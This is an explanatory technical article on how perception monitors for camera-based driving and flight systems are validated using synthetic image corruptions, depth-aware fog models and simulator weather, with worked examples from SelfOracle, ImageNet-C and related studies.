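# Synthetic corruptions and simulator shifts as test data for perception monitors

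## Perception monitors and why they are tested on artificial data

A perception monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network and raises an alarm when the network's output is probably wrong. This perception network turns camera images into quantities that a controller uses, such as a car's position in its lane or a runway's position relative to an aircraft. Engineers want a separate program because the network's own confidence is a poor guide. A neural network can deliver a wrong output with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

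A car might use a camera to stay in its lane. For every frame, the perception network outputs the car's distance from the lane centre, and the controller steers to bring that distance to zero. The engineers built the network for clear weather, so clear-weather drives are its nominal data. If the controller can tolerate an output that is off by up to 30 cm, any larger deviation is a perception error. Fog blurs the lane boundaries, and *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) reports that lane-detection algorithms that work well in good weather perform much worse in fog. When the car enters fog, the network still outputs a distance for every frame, and the controller still steers by it.

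### The parts of a monitor

The usual monitor computes a novelty score s(x), which measures how much an image x differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold θ. Monitors differ mainly in the score they use, and four families of scores cover much of this variation.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild nominal images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the score is the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy. Distance in feature space uses the perception network's own inner layers, which turn each image into a list of numbers called features, and measures how far these are from the features of the training images. A density score fits a probability distribution to the training features and rates an image by how improbable its features are. Predictive uncertainty is the spread that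 a network attaches to its estimate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses it for aircraft, together with an integrity check adapted from satellite navigation. Predictive uncertainty measures doubt about the output rather than how unfamiliar the input is, but engineers can put a threshold on it in the same way.

A lower threshold θ catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, which can cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues note that the default reactions to an alarm are to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when there is little time, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

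### A standard validation, step by step

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a monitor called SelfOracle on lane-keeping cars in a driving simulator. Their networks predicted the steering angle directly from the image, without first estimating lane position, but the test followed the usual procedure.

To fit the monitor, they first drove ten laps on each of three tracks in the simulator's default conditions, which gave 124,638 images. They then trained autoencoders on nominal images like these.

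To set the threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors on nominal images. The threshold is θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative form of that curve and ε is the false-alarm rate the engineers will accept. Only a fraction ε of nominal images should have errors above it. In their worked example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average nominal error is about 0.038, and ε = 0.01 puts the threshold near 0.065. This step uses only images of normal driving, so it requires no images of failures.

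They then applied a constructed shift, which is a deliberate change to the input for testing and can be made with image processing, simulation or a generative model. They added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle to the simulator, singly and in combination, and varied each from mild to severe over 60 seconds. Including the nominal runs, they ran 72 simulations of two laps each.

Last, they counted alarms in windows of about three seconds, labelling a window anomalous if the car crashed or left the road some four seconds after it. With ε = 0.05 and one of the two best autoencoders, SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of 526 anomalous windows (77%) and in 4.6% of windows from nominal driving, close to the intended 5%. (The paper's introduction gives a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table has 4.6% at that threshold.) At twenty windows a minute, 4.6% would mean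 roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving. Setting ε = 0.01 cut the nominal false-alarm rate to 0.2% and the share of anomalous windows caught to 56%.

Researchers still tested monitors this way in 2026. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a monitor for Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and evaluates it in two types of traffic scenario in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its authors acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensing and traffic.

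### Detecting change and detecting error

In the SelfOracle test runs with added weather, the monitor raised an alarm in 11.9% of the windows that no crash followed. Stocco and colleagues count these 1,027 alarms as false, which is fair, since the car stayed on the road. But in many of those windows the weather had changed, so the alarms would count as correct in a test of whether the monitor responds to changed weather.

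Such a test can check whether the alarm goes off when the input has changed and whether it goes off when the perception output is wrong. The two results can differ, as four frames from the lane-keeping car show.

| Frame | Input changed? | Output wrong? | How an alarm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog; the markings fade out a few metres ahead and the output is 60 cm off | Yes | Yes | Correct for change, correct for error |
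| Thin haze; the nearest markings are still sharp and the output is 5 cm off | Yes | No | Correct for change, false for error |
| Clear noon; a tar seam like those on many training roads runs beside the marking, and the output follows the seam, 60 cm off | No | Yes | False for change, correct for error |
| Clear noon, fresh paint; the output is 5 cm off | No | No | False for change, false for error |

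How often the two questions have different answers depends on the kind of shift. Fog is a covariate shift, which means that the scene looks different but contains the same kinds of object. A right answer still exists, and the network may well find it. An outlier object is of a kind absent from the training classes, such as an armchair on the road or the dog in an example from Ferreira and colleagues. A network that must assign every input to a known class cannot classify the dog correctly, so for that network the change always brings an error. The lane-keeping network can still be right, because a dog on the verge does not move the lane.

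Researchers mostly report two summary numbers, and each can be used for either question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, and it does not depend on a threshold. SelfOracle's AUROC for windows before a crash was 0.924. FPR95 is the share of negative cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set so that the monitor catches 95% of positive cases.

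Here, a "positive" is a case that ought to raise an alarm, so a single monitor has one AUROC for changed inputs and another for wrong outputs, even on the same images. Some papers reverse the labels. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), which calls AUROC and FPR95 the two most widely used metrics, treats nominal images as positive. This leaves AUROC the same, but FPR95 becomes a miss rate, the share of changed images that pass without an alarm when the monitor accepts 95% of nominal images.

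*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case against judging monitors by whether they detect changed inputs. It examines networks that classify small photographs and considers a perfect detector, which flags every changed image and no unchanged one. Across 54 combinations of network and changed dataset, this detector would in most cases still miss more than 7% of the network's errors. This was true even when the changed images showed objects of unknown classes, and the results were worse for covariate shifts.

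One of their examples shows why. A network is right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 55.2% of the same images after strong brightening. In a thousand images of each kind, that makes 63 errors among the originals and 448 among the brightened images. The flawless detector flags all thousand brightened images, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but also rejects 552 correct outputs. The percentages would change with the mix of original and brightened images. One of the errors it misses is an unaltered photograph of a frog that the network labels a ship.

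The change question is still useful. Engineers measured the lane-keeping network's accuracy in clear weather, so they can't rely on that measurement in fog, even if the output happens to be right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), who reviewed methods for detecting unfamiliar data, treat such detection as part of the wider task of demonstrating that an autonomous system is safe in novel situations. However, an alarm for untested conditions is different from an alarm for wrong outputs, and it does not help with the tar seam.

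Recent evidence from real driving recordings suggests that novelty does indicate error, but only weakly. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure when the predicted lanes were more than half a metre from the true ones on average. Density scores detected these failures with AUROCs of 0.636 to 0.729, depending on which features they used. A monitor trained on examples of the network's errors, using only the network's output, reached 0.825. The study left out frames in which no predicted lane was close enough to a true lane to be matched with it, so the results may exclude some of the worst failures.

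Some monitors are designed from the start to detect errors. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector that responds only to changes that impair a robot's performance. It infers this from a few trials, which suits a robot arm that can drop an object and try again better than a car in fog. Most evaluations still test the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the detection of errors separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes joint tests, which mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and allow for errors on both, as more realistic but under-explored.

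### Why real failures are scarce

If there were enough real errors to test on, using them would avoid most of these difficulties. But a network fit for the road makes few errors, and a monitor's catch rate can only be measured on errors that occur. If a fleet records twenty perception errors in a year and its monitor catches nineteen, the true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. For whole driving systems, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) state in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require fresh evidence. Testing a monitor takes less driving because perception errors are more common than deaths, but the problem is of the same kind.

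Provoking failures in road tests is dangerous because it exposes other people to them. Recorded driving doesn't help much either. Stocco and colleagues could not use the public driving datasets from Udacity, the online school whose simulator they worked with, because these contain no crashes or cars leaving the road. They collected 765 such episodes in the simulator.

Even when a failure occurs, it may be hard to recognise. A car on the road has no independent record of its true lane position, so engineers have to store the frames and label them afterwards. Steering errors are even harder to identify. Stocco and colleagues observe that the best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, someone would have to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. They therefore counted crashes and departures from the road instead.

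Constructed shifts remove much of this trouble. If an engineer adds fog to a labelled clear-weather image, the lane stays where it was, so the old label still holds. A simulator has the car's exact position at every moment and can repeat the same drive with and without fog any number of times. Simulation can also produce far more images. FoggyLane, a dataset for lane detection in fog that its makers described in 2025 as pioneering, has 1,423 images, while the simulated runs of Stocco and colleagues with added weather and darkness produced 656,160. Unsurprisingly, Ferreira and colleagues found that most papers on detecting this kind of shift test their monitors by injecting perturbations into test images.

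Engineers, however, want to know how many perception errors to expect in actual operation, and how many alarms will come late or not at all. To estimate this from a test on artificial data, they have to infer that a monitor that does well on constructed shifts will also do well in the field. For the lane-keeping car, this inference holds only if artificial fog both disturbs the perception network and raises the novelty score about as much as real fog does. Either condition can fail without the other. For example, if the simulated fog has a faint regular texture that real fog lacks, the texture may be what raises the score. The monitor would then pass its test but could fail to raise an alarm in real fog.

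## Image corruption suites

The easiest way to make artificial fog is to change the pixel values of a clear photograph, which requires no simulator or bad weather. A corruption suite is a fixed set of such effects, each applied to clean images at several strengths called severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known suite, Common Corruptions, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to compare image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. Researchers have since used it on networks that find objects in street scenes or assign a class to every pixel.

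### The fifteen effects

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruption effects, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and published the result as ImageNet-C. Each clean image yields 75 corrupted ones.

| Family | Effect | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | A sensor in low light |
| Noise | Shot noise | Chance variation in how much light reaches each pixel |
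| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors that leave stray coloured specks |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus |
| Blur | Frosted-glass blur | A view through frosted glass |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| Weather | Fog | Fog in front of the scene |
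| Weather | Brightness | A change in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting that raises or lowers contrast |
| Digital | Elastic | Stretching and squeezing of small regions |
| Digital | Pixelate | An enlarged low-resolution image |
| Digital | JPEG | Lossy file compression |

Gaussian noise is the simplest to write down. If pixel values x run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the corrupted value is

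x′ = clip(x + σn)

where n is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution for every pixel and colour channel, σ sets the strength, and clip cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A higher severity level means a larger σ. With σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of the values move by less than a tenth of the full range. Shot noise makes bright pixels fluctuate more than dark ones, and impulse noise replaces a random share of the pixels outright.

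Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on each corruption by adding up its error rates over the five severity levels and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Dividing adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The final score is the average of the ratios for the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

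Newer networks still make many errors on such images, so the suites remain useful for testing monitors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 networks that label every pixel and 61 object detectors, reports that accuracy has risen faster on ordinary images than on corrupted ones.

### Fog with and without distance

The fog in Common Corruptions is a random cloud pattern that the program draws anew for each image and lays over the photograph. The pattern may be thicker in one corner than in another, but it takes no account of how far away anything is. In real fog, light from a distant object has to pass more droplets than light from a near one. The standard scattering model describes this as

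I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is a pixel's colour in clear air, I is its colour in fog, A is the colour of the fog itself, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that arrives directly. The attenuation coefficient β determines how quickly that share falls with distance.

Under one common convention, visibility is the distance at which contrast drops to 2%, so β is 3.91 divided by the visibility. At 50 m visibility, β is about 0.078 per metre. For an object 20 m away, t = exp(−1.56), so about 21% of its light reaches the camera directly, and fog supplies the other 79% of what the camera records.

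For the lane-keeping car, suppose a lane marking is brighter than the asphalt by 0.5 in clear air. Fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the difference in brightness shrinks only by the factor t, to 0.34 at 5 m, 0.10 at 20 m and 0.02 at 40 m. An overlay that mixes every pixel half and half with grey would leave 0.25 at all three distances. A network that steers by the nearest markings could therefore cope with real fog and fail under the overlay, while a network that looks far ahead could do the opposite.

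### Depth-aware suites and camera faults

The scattering model needs a distance for every pixel. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) started with noisy, incomplete distances from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded with a stereo camera. To reduce the noise and fill the gaps, they divided each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough valid distances, and gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. They then computed the transmittance t from the completed distances, smoothed it without blurring across the edges in the photograph, and applied the scattering model. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five fog densities, with visibilities from about 600 m down to 50 m.

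Even with distance data, a clear-weather photograph does not always turn into a convincing foggy one. Sunny scenes, for example, keep their hard shadows. The refined set therefore includes only overcast scenes in which the program took the fog's colour from actual sky. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely annotated images met both conditions. The fog model is also limited to daylight and fog of uniform density.

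Inaccurate distances also leave artefacts in artificial fog. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) reports that colour textures from the scene had leaked into the transmission values of Foggy Cityscapes. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) attributes such artefacts to inaccurate depth and avoids them by rendering whole scenes on a computer, which gives exact distances. Such artefacts could set off a monitor in artificial fog but not in real fog.

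There is some evidence that better distances make the synthetic fog more useful. Sakaridis and colleagues retrained a network on their fog and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 34.9% to 37.8% with the full method, but only to 36.2% when they filled the holes in the distance data with the nearest available distance. With so few photographs, the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

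*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) offers 20 effects, 17 of which use the geometry of the scene. Motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones, and defocus can blur the road ahead while the foreground stays sharp. Other effects cast shadows, tilt the camera or move it until one object hides another. Some effects need a full 3D model of the scene, but many need only a distance for each pixel, which a second network can estimate from an ordinary photograph. Kar and colleagues made the same corrupted images from estimated and from true distances, and a test network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.79.

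They also checked realism by comparing their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial image-effects program, on 200 images. They chose this comparison because labelled images with real corruptions are expensive and scarce. The correlation between a network's errors on the two versions was 0.80, but this only shows that two artificial methods agree.

Camera faults can also corrupt images, even in perfect weather. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) examines how each part of a vehicle camera (lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor) can fail and how each failure affects the image. The accompanying software library reproduces many of these faults, including scratched lenses, dirt, condensation, dead pixels, dark bands and missing colour processing. The paper tests six object detectors on street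 images altered in 130 configurations, including 36 dirt patterns and 25 blur strengths. The weakest blur averages each pixel over a one-by-one block, which leaves the image unchanged. A monitor test that counted those images as corrupted would wrongly penalise the monitor for not raising an alarm.

The library includes faults that Common Corruptions lacks, but it does not give their frequencies. Ceccarelli and Secci had no reference data for credibly rating the risk of each fault. A monitor's average performance over the 130 configurations would therefore not match its expected performance on a real fleet, where a dirty lens is presumably far more common than a broken colour filter.

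### Running a monitor on a suite

Suppose the engineers of the lane-keeping car have set their monitor's threshold on clear-weather images and held back another 1,000 labelled clear frames. The suite turns these into 75,000 corrupted frames. For each corrupted frame, the engineers record the novelty score, whether it exceeds the threshold, and whether the network's output is off by more than 30 cm. They keep the threshold fixed, because readjusting it for each effect would use knowledge that the car won't have.

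They can then record a result for each effect and level. Suppose that at fog level 3 the output is wrong in 200 of the 1,000 frames, and the monitor raises an alarm in 600 frames, including 150 of those 200. It detects 60% of the changed images and 75% of the errors, but it also rejects 450 of the 800 correct outputs. The 1,000 clear frames give the false-alarm rate in normal conditions.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues published a small example of this procedure, a brightness experiment that used an idealised detector in place of a real monitor. Brightness is one of the suite's 15 effects. The much larger runs in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* test networks without monitors, so they can show which effects cause many errors but not whether a monitor would flag those errors.

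That study summarises each network by its worst result across all effects at a given severity, alongside the average. This is worth copying for monitors, because the worst result would reveal a monitor that catches nearly every error under noise but almost none under fog, even if its average is respectable.

### What a severity level measures

Severity levels have no physical unit. Level 3 fog does not correspond to any particular visibility and need not be as harmful as level 3 brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their levels as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested pixel-labelling networks only at level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

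Almost any monitor can detect an image that noise has nearly destroyed, and missing a barely visible change usually does no harm. The hard cases lie in between, where the network starts to fail but the image still looks fairly normal. How many test images fall in that range depends on the corruption strengths, which were chosen for a different purpose.

One remedy is to tie severity to human perception. Kar and colleagues used SSIM, a formula that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is meant to approximate how similar they look to people. Where an effect had a counterpart in Common Corruptions, they adjusted its strength until the average SSIM matched at each level, and they kept the other effects within a similar range. This makes the two suites comparable, but the new suite's severity levels are based on those of the old one, not on judgments by human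 observers. SSIM also doesn't account for which part of the picture matters. Two foggy images can have the same SSIM even if the lane markings are visible in only one.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie instead matched severity to network error, setting the strengths of a new group of corruptions so that a classifier with standard training had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. This controls how many errors there are for a monitor to catch, but only for that network. A more robust network would make fewer errors at the same severity, which would change the monitor's test.

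Physical units would be better still, since an engineer could compare them with weather records. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) argues for quantities such as millimetres of rain per hour, but notes that matching simulated rain to a real rate is difficult. Fog is easier because its scattering model includes visibility, though two test reports could both give results for 50 m visibility and describe noticeably different fog. Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which 5% of an object's light still arrives directly, instead of 2%, so their attenuation coefficient β for 50 m is about 0.06 per metre. In their fog, 30% of the light from an object 20 m away arrives directly, compared with 21% under the other convention.

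### Clues that real conditions lack

Common Corruptions varies its effects from image to image, so each image gets a different fog pattern. This is sensible for unrelated photographs, but in a video the fog would change abruptly from one frame to the next. Real fog changes slowly, and dirt on a lens stays in place.

Drawing corruptions independently for each frame overstates the performance of any monitor that judges several frames together. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 30% of foggy frames, and a stretch of ten frames counts as caught if the monitor raises an alarm in at least one of them. If the misses are independent, the monitor catches 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of the stretches. If the fog and the score stay nearly constant within a stretch, it catches only about 30%. Results on real video would usually lie between these two figures, because the road also changes from frame to frame.

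Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, which has sequences of more than 30 frames. For blur, snow, brightness and changes of viewpoint, each frame slightly alters the one before, but in the noise sequences the noise is drawn separately for each frame. ImageNet-P is made from still photographs, so it doesn't show moving traffic or an approaching bend, and its changes are deliberately small.

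Pixel statistics can also reveal a corruption. On smooth asphalt, neighbouring pixels might differ by about 0.01. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the typical difference to about 0.11. A simple detector that averages these differences over the image would separate noisy frames from clean ones almost perfectly, without any information about lanes. A sophisticated monitor may achieve a high AUROC by relying on the same differences. Running the simple detector on the same frames shows how much of the monitor's performance it can match.

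A monitor that uses noise as a clue is not necessarily at fault, because real sensors also produce noise in the dark. The clue is a problem when it comes from how the test images were made. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries traces of compression. If the clean images were not saved the same way, a monitor can tell the two groups apart by these traces. Saving both groups the same way removes this clue. The leaked colour textures in Foggy Cityscapes are harder to remove, since they occur only where there is fog.

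### When training resembles the test

Engineers often train networks on altered copies of images, a practice called augmentation, to make the networks less sensitive to those alterations. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the suite's corruptions, because that would make a network look more robust than it is. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving out those exact corruptions is not enough to prevent this.

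In the first example, classifiers trained on images made by overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph did far better on motion-blurred test images than one trained on clean images. Their training data contained no motion blur, but the overlapping copies look much like it. Augmentation that changed only colours gave no such benefit.

To measure resemblance, they passed images through a network before and after each alteration and averaged the change in its features. They then took the distance between a test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest one, not the average, because a network can learn from rare examples. In one trial, classifiers did well on impulse noise even when only a tiny share of the training images contained it. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation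 above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 effects. (Brightness was one of the exceptions.)

They then built a second suite. From 30 new effects they selected the ten that least resembled ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinarily trained network about the same. Every augmentation method they tested had a higher error on the new suite. Three of the methods show how much the losses varied:

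| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| ANT (noise that a second network learns to make difficult) | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple image changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 percentage points to 1.1, while AugMix's shrank from 8.9 to 5.3. ANT comes from *A simple way to make neural networks robust*, which reported the best ImageNet-C results for a commonly used network and argued that overfitting did not explain them. The retest partly supports this, since ANT still beat ordinary training by 3.8 points, but it lost more than half of its advantage. Networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the smaller advantages probably weren't just due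 to the new effects being harder.

These experiments measured classifiers, but overlap can also distort a monitor's test. If the engineers trained or tuned the monitor on corrupted images, it may have learned what the suite looks like, and its score is weak evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar conditions. If they augmented the perception network's training data instead, the network makes fewer errors on the suite, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms is false. A monitor that uses the network's own features is also likely to react less to corrupted images, because augmentation trains the network to treat altered and clean images alike. Ceccarelli and Secci note that one of their detectors was trained with random brightness and contrast changes and the others were not, which might make it more robust to those faults.

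Keeping some effects back for a final test is the obvious safeguard. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra effects for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Mintun and colleagues object that these resemble the main 15 too closely to be an independent check. They recommend dividing effects into dissimilar groups, one for development and one for the final test. For a monitor, this would mean, for example, choosing the score and threshold without using the weather effects.

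### Cheap, repeatable and labelled

The main defence of corruption suites is that without them there is often almost no test data. Sakaridis and colleagues could assemble only 101 photographs of real fog and annotated 33 of them in fine detail, while their program produced 20,550 foggy images. Kar and colleagues made about a million corrupted images from 16,000 originals. Their depth-aware focus effect takes 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur, so the extra realism adds little computing time once the depths are known.

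Suites are also repeatable, whereas real fog doesn't return to the same road at the same density. Two teams can run different monitors on identical images, and one team can rerun the test after every software change. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set partly to stop researchers from changing the test between papers or selecting the effects that suited their method.

The clear-weather labels remain valid for most effects, but effects that move the camera need new labels, which a 3D model of the scene can supply. In very dense fog with 50 m visibility, less than a thousandth of the light from a car 100 m ahead reaches the camera directly, too little to change the value of an ordinary 8-bit pixel, but the car is still labeled. This case is useful for testing a monitor because the network cannot detect the car, so an alarm is the right response.

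These advantages make suites useful for finding weaknesses early and comparing versions of a monitor. It is less clear whether the scores carry over to real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues found that networks' average accuracy on Common Corruptions tracked their accuracy in real bad weather fairly well, although the match for fog was weak. They did not test any monitor's alarms.

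## Simulated weather and lighting in driving and flight simulators

A driving or flight simulator holds a three-dimensional model of the scene and draws each image from the vehicle's current position, so a network's mistake on one image affects the next. If the network steers the car too far left, the next image shows the road from further left. Such a closed-loop test can show whether a perception error leads to a crash. A corruption suite alters existing photographs, so a mistake on one image has no effect on the next.

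A simulator provides the exact distance to every surface, which the fog formula needs, as well as the car's true position. It also simulates the passage of time, so fog can thicken over a minute instead of changing abruptly between frames.

### From a weather setting to the next frame

For the lane-keeping car, one cycle of a closed-loop test has five steps:

1. The renderer computes how the scene looks from the car's position xₜ under a weather setting w, such as a fog density or an hour of the day.
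2. A camera model converts this view into pixel values, ideally with the blur, noise and exposure of a real camera. Together, the first two steps give the image Iₜ = S(xₜ, w).
3. The perception network estimates the lane position, ŷₜ = N(Iₜ), and the monitor computes its novelty score from the same image.
4. The controller turns the estimate into a steering command, uₜ = K(ŷₜ).
5. A model of the car's motion gives the next position, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and the cycle starts again.

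The camera model can be very simple. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) tests an aircraft that taxis by camera, using automated screen captures from a flight simulator as the camera's output. These images have lens blur or sensor noise only if the simulator's graphics add them.

### Counting failures and alarms in SelfOracle

Much of the later work on simulated driving failures builds on SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor whose validation was the example in the first section. Stocco and colleagues extended the Udacity simulator, which runs on a commercial game engine. They simulated rain, fog and snow with moving particles, generating 100 to 10,000 per second for rain, 100 to 2,000 for fog and 100 to 800 for snow. Three publicly available steering networks, including Nvidia's DAVE-2, each drove on three tracks under eight conditions.

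The simulator labelled the failures, counting contact between the car and anything other than the road as a crash or a departure from the road. The program then put the car back in a safe position and continued the drive, so 72 short runs could produce 765 failures.

An alarm counted as a detection only in the 30-frame window that ended 50 frames before a failure. The 60 frames after a failure did not count, because the car was still recovering. A failure was therefore scored only if it came at least 140 frames, or some 12 to 14 seconds, after the previous one. This is presumably why the 765 failures gave only 526 anomalous windows.

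How false alarms are counted has a larger effect on the results. Stocco and colleagues reason that the first alarm would already start a recovery manoeuvre, so they leave out false alarms that follow it without a break. Their published counts allow an estimate of how many they left out. One weak autoencoder never raised an alarm at its stricter threshold, so its results give the total number of windows without a following crash in the weather runs, 16,242. For the monitor that caught 77% of anomalous windows, the paper lists 7,622 silent windows and 1,027 false alarms, so the remaining 7,593 windows must be continuing alarms.

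On this reading, the alarm was on in about 53% of the windows that no crash followed, in stretches averaging 20 to 25 seconds, while the published false-alarm rate is 11.9%. The AUROC of 0.924 probably also leaves out the windows with repeated alarms, because a monitor that catches 77% of anomalous windows and raises an alarm in 53% of the others can't have an AUROC above 0.88. Leaving out repeated alarms would be reasonable if the first one stopped the car, but Stocco and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded images after the drives, so no alarm could stop it.

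Early warnings are also harder to interpret when alarms last a long time. Detection barely declined when the alarm had to come six seconds before the failure, but Stocco and colleagues caution that the steadily increasing weather effects on their tracks may explain this. If the weather stays bad for 20 seconds, an alarm six seconds before a crash may be a response to the weather alone.

The monitor still did much better than an input check from an earlier system called DeepRoad. That check compares each image's features with those of a sample of training images. Stocco and colleagues' own version of it had a catch rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, counted the same way.

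### Measuring the network's own doubt

SelfOracle's autoencoder has no access to the steering network, so it can't detect a fault inside that network unless the fault also changes what the camera sees. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests two scores that come from steering networks themselves. The first is the spread of steering angles across a deep ensemble, which is a set of copies of the network trained from different random starting values. The second uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and measures the spread of the steering angles across those runs.

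The comparison used recordings of 265 failures. Some happened in the extreme weather of the SelfOracle runs, some in milder rain, fog and snow, and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks driving. The monitors included SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which scores maps of the image regions that most influence the steering. The table averages results for alarms required one, two and three seconds before a failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

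| Monitor | Caught, extreme weather | Caught, milder weather | Caught, faulty networks | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle nearly matched the ensembles in extreme weather but missed 43% of the failures of faulty networks. These misses fit the weakness of novelty monitors, since the weather in those runs was normal. In milder weather, the share of failures SelfOracle caught fell from 98% one second ahead to 62% three seconds ahead, while the share caught by the ensemble of ten fell from 100% to 79%. At 30 mph, the simulated car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

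The ensembles' lead is probably somewhat overstated. Grewal and colleagues tried many configurations and five alarm thresholds, then reported each method at the threshold that worked best on the test recordings. An engineer has to choose the threshold before the failures occur. The ensembles also seem to have scored images from drives that other networks had steered, so in the third group they could not have measured the faulty network's own doubt. They may instead have reacted to the unusual positions into which it had steered the car. (The paper is also inconsistent about precision, which it says uses false alarms from normal runs in one place and from anomalous conditions in another.)

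The extra networks don't necessarily slow the car's computer much. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 12.8 milliseconds for SelfOracle.

More recent work also uses failure prediction to choose which tests to run. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) compute possible future positions of a car in CARLA, identify near misses, and run slightly altered versions of those scenes. This exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than random testing. The method could provide more failures for testing monitors, but a sample chosen this way would not show how often failures occur in ordinary driving.

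### Rain and emergency braking in CARLA

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses CARLA's precipitation setting to test a monitor for emergency braking. The perception network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a controller brakes based on that distance and the car's speed. Heavy rain can make the estimate so wrong that the car hits the obstacle. The training images had precipitation values from 0 to 20, and the test included values above 20.

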